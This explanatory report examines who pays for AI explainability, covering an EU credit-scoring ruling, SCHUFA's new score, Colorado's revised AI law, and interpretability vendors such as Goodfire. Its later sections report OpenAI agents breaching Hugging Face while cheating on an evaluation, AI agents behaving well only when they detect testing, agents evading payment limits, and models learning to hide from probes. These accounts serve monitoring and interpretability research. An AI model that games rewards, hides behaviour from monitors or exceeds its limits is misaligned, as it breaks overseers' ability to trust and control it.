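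The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose a phone company requires a score of 600 and an applicant has 560. The scoring firm could change one fact at a time and run the model again:

| Change | New score | Approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Five years at the same address instead of one | 585 | No |
| No unpaid bill last year | 640 | Yes |
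| Both | 655 | Yes |

The applicant learns that the unpaid bill made the difference. Each row faithfully shows what the model computes for those inputs, although the firm chooses which changes to show. The firm can produce the table without knowing how the model works internally. SAFE Finance Blog, published by a German financial research institute, describes the Court's suggestion as pragmatic-sounding. The suggestion is also cheap to follow, so a vendor of interpretability tools would have trouble using the ruling to justify a high price.

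An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the firm disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave each of the woman's characteristics, and a list of scores produced by the same method over about a year. She could have used this information to check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally let trade secrets override the right to an explanation. An applicant will therefore often depend on an official to verify an explanation, and the official will need the skill to do so.

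After the ruling, the national court still has to decide the woman's own case, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### SCHUFA's new points table

SCHUFA has responded to the demand for explanations by changing its model. Its new score adds up points for twelve criteria and replaces a method that used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. Someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 of the maximum 999 points for that, while someone who has just settled a default gets 100. SCHUFA publishes the criteria and their values, so people can calculate their own scores.

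SCHUFA announced the score in April 2025, two months after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. That is too little time to develop a new scoring system, so the ruling probably didn't prompt the work, though the 2023 case may have contributed. PPC Land reports that a German court later used the announcement against the company, because it saw no plausible reason for SCHUFA to keep refusing a detailed explanation of someone's score when it had already promised full transparency for future scores.

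SCHUFA's customers have been slow to switch to its new, readable score. In an undated notice, SCHUFA wrote that about 25% of the companies using its older industry scores had adopted the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected adoption to rise to about 50% of the companies and 25 of the 100 largest customers by the end of 2026. Banks generally need to notify their supervisors and get approval before they change scores, so the slow adoption doesn't necessarily mean that large customers dislike a readable score. SCHUFA has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch.

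The published table doesn't explain the score a company uses until that company switches from the older model. Someone could calculate an excellent score from the table and still be refused by a phone company that uses the older model for its industry. Similarly, the score the Austrian customer saw didn't match the assessment used to decide her case.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organizations (vzbv), analyzes complaints about the new score that consumer advisers received between March and May 2026. Some people couldn't tell why their rating had fallen when their finances hadn't changed, and SCHUFA answered specific questions with general information. One man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debt received a score of 695. The advisers selected striking cases, so the complaints don't show how common these problems are.

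Other complaints suggest that people understood the score well enough to object to it. They thought it was unfair that moving house, changing banks or having no old credit card could lower their score. One asked, "What does my home have to do with my finances?" An applicant who knows only that the computer refused them can't raise this objection. A points table shows which facts matter, but a person may still want to know why a recent move predicts missed payments. SCHUFA would need to show them evidence about past borrowers to answer that.

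When vzbv published its analysis in June 2026, German law was due to become stricter. A new section of the country's data protection act, scheduled to apply from November 2026, sets specific rules for credit scoring, including on transparency and the data that companies may use. vzbv expects the section's effect to depend on whether it addresses the problems people have reported.

### What practitioners expect companies to do

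For *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025), Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci approached 50 people and interviewed eight European experts about explainability under the AI Act between December 2024 and March 2025. The experts agreed that what explainability means depends on who needs the explanation, but on little else about its meaning. One said that SHAP and similar tools were too technical for most users.

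Several complained that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. They feared that companies would respond with what one called "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". Others said few companies had the technical skills to use explanation methods well, and two thought making a model more transparent usually makes it less accurate. Rudin disputes this trade-off for data made up of well-defined measurements, which includes most data lenders use.

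These interviews are weak evidence of how companies will behave. The experts predicted box-ticking but didn't describe companies they had seen do it. None of them worked for a bank, hospital or insurer, and several worked for consultancies or AI companies that could gain from selling help with compliance. Their prediction is plausible mainly because it matches what Edelman found when employers had to comply with a vague discrimination law.

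Compliance costs give a rough idea of how much a vendor could earn. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a developer €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, and a deployer might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission made these forecasts before lawmakers finished the text. If they are roughly right, an explanation tool that a developer bought only to comply would have to cost well under €7,000 per system, because that figure also covers documentation, data checks and testing.

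The postponement should eventually show how much of this spending depends on the law. A company that wants explanations to improve its own decisions has no reason to stop buying them because a deadline has moved by 16 months. It is too early to tell whether spending has changed, because the new dates became law only in July 2026 and companies that budget annually may not adjust until 2027. A company that waits may also still value explanations and only want to read the standards before choosing a product.

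### Colorado no longer requires the reasons

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. Businesses had objected to its wide-ranging duties to manage risks and assess the impact of their systems, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM (2026). The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), on May 14, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and education. It covers software whose output materially influences the decision.

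| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty to take reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programs and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution and the data used | The decision and the system's role, with details of the data on request |
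| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The most important change for explainability is in the notice a company must give after an adverse decision. The 2024 law would have required the company to state its principal reasons, while the 2026 law gives it 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. A landlord could write, "We declined your application. A screening program gave you a low score, which we considered along with your references." The applicant could then ask for the program's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The landlord could provide all of this without knowing why the score was low.

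The law does require more understanding of the software when a rejected person asks for a human review. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the software's output, must consider other evidence, and can't simply accept the output. A landlord using a points table could show the reviewer the table. With a complex model, the landlord would probably need a feature attribution from the vendor. This could create some demand for explanations, but a company has to offer a review only where it is commercially reasonable, a term the law doesn't define.

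Colorado also gives companies more control over trade secrets than the EU does. A company may withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so. The person has no right under this law to have a court or regulator weigh the secret against their interest in an explanation.

Colorado's law will probably create few new customers for explanations in the industries that buy the most of them. A lender's federal credit notice is enough if the lender adds a short statement about the software to cover what Colorado requires. Insurers covered by the state's separate insurance law count as compliant in their insurance business. Colorado hospitals are exempt from most of the law except as employers, though they must tell patients in general terms that they use such technology. Medical devices under FDA oversight are also exempt. Employers, landlords and schools therefore have the most new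 work.

Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. That employee might be able to check whether companies send notices, but would have little time to investigate whether the notices are accurate.

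### The lawsuit and the missing rules

When enforcement starts may depend on a lawsuit by xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. The company challenged Colorado's 2024 law in federal court in April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). The court paused the law on April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

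The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also appears to cover the replacement. It refers to conduct up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI has not yet filed, and it includes laws that replaced the 2024 act during the same legislative session. xAI's deadline seems to be 28 days after the state adopts final rules, though Bloomberg Government reports that passing a replacement law would also start that period. If the attorney general adopted the rules on January 1, xAI would have until January 29 to file, and companies might be safe from enforcement until 14 days after a ruling. The Justice Department's argument may be weaker against the new law, which no longer contains a special duty to prevent discrimination by AI.

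Colorado's attorney general must adopt the rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The rules can include standards for describing the software's role and examples for particular industries. A landlord can use the same two sentences for every applicant with a low score unless the rules require companies to name the main factors behind a score. That requirement would restore much of what the legislature removed in May.

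## Who pays for explainability software and for interpretability of large models

In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI, and Colorado dropped its requirement that companies state their reasons. Sellers of explanations therefore can't expect new laws to bring them many customers soon, and have to rely on existing demand. Amodei pointed to such demand in April 2025, when he wrote that the opacity of AI models is "literally a legal blocker" for some uses, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He also hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage where explanations are "at a premium".

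Amodei made the second claim partly to challenge competitors. He wanted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do more interpretability research, and said that competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain this advantage should invest more too. He gave no figures for what customers would pay, so this claim is harder to check than the legal one.

### The legal barrier in mortgage lending

A mortgage lender must state its principal reasons for refusing a loan, but it doesn't have to know how its model works internally. It can use an opaque boosted-tree model because it can estimate Shapley values from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

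Amodei was writing mainly about generative AI, where his claim is stronger. Suppose a bank gives a large language model an applicant's payslips, bank statements and a letter about a missed payment, and the model recommends a refusal. The bank can ask the model why, but the answer is also generated text and may not describe what led to the recommendation. If the bank can't identify the real reasons, it can't send a lawful notice, so it can't let the model make that decision.

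Even then, the bank may not need to look inside the network. It could remove the letter or change a payslip, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. Or it could use the language model only to extract facts, such as monthly income and the number of missed payments, and let a points table decide. The reasons would come from the table, and the bank would lose only what the language model could learn from the rest of the file. If that information would be worth $300,000 a year in better lending decisions, the bank should pay at most $300,000 a year for interpretability that makes the language model lawful to use.

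Another reason Amodei gives, besides notices, is that developers can't set firm limits on how their models will behave, and a few mistakes could be very harmful in high-stakes finance. A bank might buy interpretability to reduce this risk, but it could also choose a simpler, cheaper control because US guidance on bank models doesn't cover generative AI.

### Earlier vendors moved into monitoring

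Start-ups have tried to sell explanations before. Fiddler, founded in 2018, first presented itself as an explainable AI company. Its co-founder Krishna Gade had worked at Facebook on showing users why posts appeared in their feeds. TruEra grew out of Carnegie Mellon University research on measuring how much each input influences a model's output. Arthur, a start-up from the same period, combined explanations with checks for bias and falling accuracy.

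All three had to compete with free software. Researchers released LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and Microsoft and IBM published free explanation toolkits in 2019. A data scientist could install any of these in minutes, and free tools were competitive with paid ones in the FinRegLab and Stanford test. A vendor therefore had to charge for something else, such as screens that non-programmers could use or records for an auditor.

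The vendors could charge for monitoring every month. Suppose self-employed people rise from 10% to 25% of a lender's applicants, and the lender's model becomes less accurate. Monitoring software alerts the lender to both changes, and a feature attribution can then help show whether the change in applicants caused the drop in accuracy. The lender buys the software to avoid losses, and the explanation is one useful part of it.

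Language models pushed the vendors further toward monitoring. A company whose chatbot has invented a refund policy seldom gets much help from a list of the most influential words in a 2,000-word prompt. It would rather catch the false answer before a customer sees it. Arthur introduced a filter for language models in 2023, and Fiddler now sells "observability", the industry's term for monitoring AI systems in use. The data company Snowflake announced in May 2024 that it would buy TruEra, mainly to monitor and evaluate AI applications. In 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave acquired Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking and monitoring models.

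Explanations evidently weren't profitable enough to keep these companies focused on them, but this history doesn't prove that customers refused to pay for them. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, businesses wanted help with chatbots and investors wanted to fund that work, so even a vendor with a healthy explanation business might have changed direction.

### How a probe works

The newer companies sell access to the calculation inside the network, which SHAP doesn't examine. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called activations. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. A probe is a small model that uses these numbers to estimate whether a particular concept is present.

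Suppose a mortgage lender wants to know whether its language model picks up applicants' sex from files that never mention it. An engineer would:

1. collect several thousand files from applicants whose sex the lender has on record elsewhere;
2. run the files through the model and save the activations from one layer;
3. fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates women from men;
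4. test the probe on files that played no part in fitting it.

The usual formula is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. A simple example has only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and a constant of −1. A file with activations of 2 and 1 then gives a sum of 1 and a 73% probability that the applicant is a woman. A file with activations of 0.5 and 1.5 gives a sum of −1.75 and a probability of 15%.

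An accurate probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that it affects the decision. To test that, the engineer can remove it from the activations and run the remaining layers again:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

In the first file, the activations change from 2 and 1 to about 1.08 and 1.62, which makes w · h′ zero. If the predicted risk of default then falls from 30% to 24%, the information the engineer removed was raising the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, the lender can't be sure that sex had no effect, because other activations may contain the same information.

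### How a sparse autoencoder works

An engineer has to choose a concept before building a probe, so finding concepts nobody has thought of requires another method. Researchers could examine neurons one at a time, but most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

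A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a second, simpler network that converts the activations *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>h + b<sub>e</sub>)

ĥ = W<sub>d</sub>f + b<sub>d</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder learns the numbers in the *W*s and *b*s by minimizing ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣf<sub>i</sub>. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalizes using a lot of features, with λ setting how heavily.

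A network with two neurons might represent three concepts. "Late payment" adds (1, 0) to the activations, "unemployed" adds (0, 1) and "student" adds (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (1.2, 1.6) could then come from "student" at a strength of 2, or from "late payment" at 1.2 and "unemployed" at 1.6. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the autoencoder selects "student" because its total strength is lower (2 instead of 2.8). This is usually a sensible guess, because few of the concepts a network represents are relevant to any one text, but it is wrong if the applicant is unemployed and has a late payment.

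The features have no names at first. A researcher, or more often another AI model, labels a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of those in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then helps produce "Austin". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing graphs of these links. The software works on popular open-weights models, which anyone can download, but it only partly reveals the steps behind an output.

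### Could a lender state a feature as a reason?

Neither tool alone produces a lawful reason for a credit denial. A lender would have to show that a feature affected the decision, that it was labeled correctly, and that the list left out nothing more important.

Suppose a language model predicts a 30% risk of default for an applicant, and the lender refuses anyone above 25%. Turning off a feature labeled "gap in employment" lowers the predicted risk to 22%, while turning off "late payments" lowers it to 27%. This is fairly good evidence that employment history is the main reason to give for the refusal. But the lender could get similar evidence by editing the application to fill the gap and running the model again, without access to the network's internals or trust in the feature's label.

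A more promising design uses features to build the decision rule itself. Contrary Research, which analyzes start-ups for investors, describes how Ember, a product from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, can classify financial news as positive or negative. Ember finds features associated with each kind of news and trains a small decision tree on them, so every branch depends on how active one named feature is. A lender could do the same with the text in a loan file. Anyone could read the rule, and the lender could state which branches led to a refusal.

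The labels could still be wrong. If 200 refused applications strongly activated a feature labeled "irregular income", but 30 of them came from people with seasonal jobs and steady pay, the lender would have given 15% of the group a false reason. The lender would need people to check the labels against real files, much as lenders now need people to write and check reason codes.

Interpretability has a clearer advantage when the input is hard to edit. A model might infer an applicant's sex or national origin from many small details in a letter, and an engineer can't easily remove them all. A probe could reveal the inference in an afternoon. But a lender may prefer not to run one now that Regulation B covers only intentional discrimination. A lender that learns its model infers sex and keeps using the model will have more trouble claiming that any discrimination was unintentional.

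### What Goodfire's partners use it for

Goodfire is the best-funded company that specializes in this work, so its customers are a good place to look for demand. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, and McGrath had previously co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Here are the known uses, sorted by purpose:

| Organization | Use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prima Mente | Finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a biological model | Scientific discovery |
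| Arc Institute | Finding biological concepts in Evo 2, a DNA model | Scientific discovery |
| Radical AI | Materials science | Scientific discovery |
| Mayo Clinic | Studying genomics models | Scientific discovery, perhaps later validation |
| Rakuten, Apollo Research, Haize Labs | Fine-tuning models, making them more secure and drawing better scientific conclusions | Mainly model improvement |
| OpenAI | Assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Monitoring |

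Goodfire also names Microsoft as a partner but does not describe the work. None of the known uses is to produce an explanation for a regulator. The closest may be faster audits for personal data, since privacy law gives companies a reason to find such data. Contrary Research lists these audits among the benefits early partners reported.

Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system, is working with Goodfire on research. Goodfire says they are trying to find out what genomics models have learned, which may include new biomarkers (measurable signs of disease), and that understanding the models better might also help validate them. This is very different from a hospital committee paying for explanations of individual patients' results.

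Scientific customers, unlike most buyers, can use an explanation without trusting it, because they can test what it suggests. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company studied a model built by Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's. Researchers can test such a biomarker on new patients. A biomarker that works is valuable even if the account of how the model used it was partly wrong. A lender cannot run a comparable test on a reason code before sending it to the applicant.

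Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* is also aimed at companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Goodfire promises to show whether a prediction reflects real understanding or a spurious correlation, which the hospitals with the pneumonia network needed to know. It also offers checks for problems such as undertraining. In September 2026 the company's product menu had versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision, but none for lending or insurance.

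Regulated firms may still become interested. In May 2026, Goodfire announced that it had obtained a SOC 2 Type II certification, an outside auditor's report on its security controls. The certification would help Goodfire sell to a bank, but AI developers and drug companies also ask for it.

### Investment and prices

Investors have put at least $207 million into Goodfire. It raised $7 million in August 2024, then $50 million in 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Anthropic took part in that round, and Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

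Goodfire has not published its revenue, and none of these figures measures it. The valuation reflects what investors think the company could be worth, and a company can reach such a valuation with few paying customers. Some of the organizations in the table may pay nothing, because Goodfire uses the words "partner", "collaborator" and "customer" loosely.

Goodfire's prices are better evidence, and they have risen far above the cost of running the software. Ember originally cost $1.90 per million tokens for Llama 3.3 70B and $0.35 for a smaller model. At the higher rate, a lender could have processed 10,000 loan files of 5,000 tokens each for $95. Goodfire's newer product, Silico, is an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments. It costs companies $1,000 per user per month, and research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost seven figures, according to The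 Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

The difference suggests that customers mostly pay for expertise. Anthropic and others give away tools for examining open models, so Goodfire's advantage is knowing which experiments to run and what the results mean. Silico offers some of that knowledge for about a hundredth of the price of a large project. To earn $50 million a year from Silico alone, Goodfire would need about 4,200 users. Few organizations train large models, so Goodfire probably also needs the large projects, or customers who only adapt other companies' models.

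Goodfire's competitors have chosen similar markets. According to Contrary Research, Tilde raised $8 million and moved towards infrastructure for training interpretability models, while Reticular studies models of proteins. Wisent, a smaller company, sells guardrails that detect and change a model's behavior. Contrary Research bases part of its case for Goodfire on a forecast that the explainable AI market will reach about $25 billion by 2030, but the customers it names are mostly developers and scientists.

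### AI developers as customers

The strongest sign of willingness to pay is that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, a startup that decodes how AI models think, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, as OpenAI staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

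A price above $5 billion would be at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. OpenAI only explored the purchase, and an acquirer would also be paying for scarce researchers and for technology that a competitor might otherwise buy. Even so, OpenAI explored it just after a failure that it didn't understand, and no rule required it to spend billions on understanding that failure.

Goodfire's research since then addresses the same problem. Reward hacking means earning the training reward without doing the task properly, for example by finding the answer key to a test. Goodfire reported in September that an internal signal accompanies this behavior and that probes can detect it in real time. Probes suit this job because they need so little compute. One probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs roughly 70 billion. Having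 a second language model check every action would take far more compute than using probes.

A buyer can also measure how well a monitor works. Suppose agents engage in reward hacking on one task in 1,000, and a probe catches 95% of those cases but wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks. In 100,000 tasks, it would catch 95 of the 100 cases and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. The developer would need a second check on flagged tasks, but would have 1,094 tasks to examine instead of 100,000. It can estimate how much money that saves, which is much harder to do for an explanation that makes a loan officer feel better informed.

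Goodfire is also one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow the assessments. He also objected that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presents the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, so political pressure may explain some of its interest.

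Anthropic mostly uses interpretability on its own models. In an exercise Amodei describes, one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He hopes such checks will eventually work like a brain scan for the most capable models before they are released. Anthropic doesn't seem to sell explanations of Claude's individual outputs as a separate product, and no bank or insurer has said publicly that it chose Claude because of interpretability.

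Among regulated firms, the most concrete example is still the method that two Barclays analysts developed in-house, and it too is for monitoring.

### Why interpretability could sell where older tools did not

SHAP and LIME need only a model's inputs and outputs, which made them easy for anyone to copy. Explaining Claude's internal workings requires its weights (the numbers it learned in training), which Anthropic doesn't release. If customers ever want such explanations, Anthropic can charge for them without competing against free software. A company that wants to explain an open model's internal workings can use free tools, but may still need a firm like Goodfire to interpret the results.

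The new methods may also detect problems that older ones can't. An AI agent might behave well during a test because it has detected that it is being tested, and its outputs would then show nothing wrong. Amodei compares relying on outputs in such cases to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. A bank that lets an agent move money has the same problem, so it would have good reason to buy a probe that could detect when the agent was about to evade a payment limit, even if no examiner asked about it.

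Better understanding can also improve the product. Goodfire reports that it used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. It has also developed a way to predict, before training, which concepts a dataset will change. Customers who don't care about explanations will still pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Training on internal signals carries a risk because the model may learn to hide what a probe was built to detect, but a developer can keep separate probes for monitoring.

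On this view, older vendors earned little from explanations because their products explained small models that analysts could usually test in other ways. Language models are harder to test and do more on their own, so understanding their internal workings should become more valuable as companies give them more authority.

### Why regulated firms may still not pay

Much of that argument concerns AI developers, but a bank or insurer usually rents a model over the internet and never receives the weights. It therefore can't run Goodfire's tools on Claude or GPT and has to rely on the developer to monitor the model. If the developer uses interpretability to halve hallucinations, the bank benefits, but it pays for a more accurate model and may not know or care how the developer achieved it. A competitor that achieved the same accuracy with better training data could charge the same price.

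A bank could avoid this by running an open model itself. It could then examine the model with free tools, but it would still have to decide whether a seven-figure research project was a better use of money than more testing or more staff to review the model's decisions.

The methods are also incomplete. In April 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, though Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems by 2027. A researcher can use a list of features that misses most of a model's concepts, because one good lead is enough, but a lender that has to state its principal reasons needs to know that the list includes the most important one.

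The current rules also don't reward a lender for using interpretability to meet that standard. Amodei argued in 2025 that it was too early for governments to require developers to run the "brain scans" of models he proposed, because nobody knew what such a law should require. He preferred requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. That rule would apply to Anthropic and its competitors, and would give a mortgage lender no new reason to buy interpretability tools.
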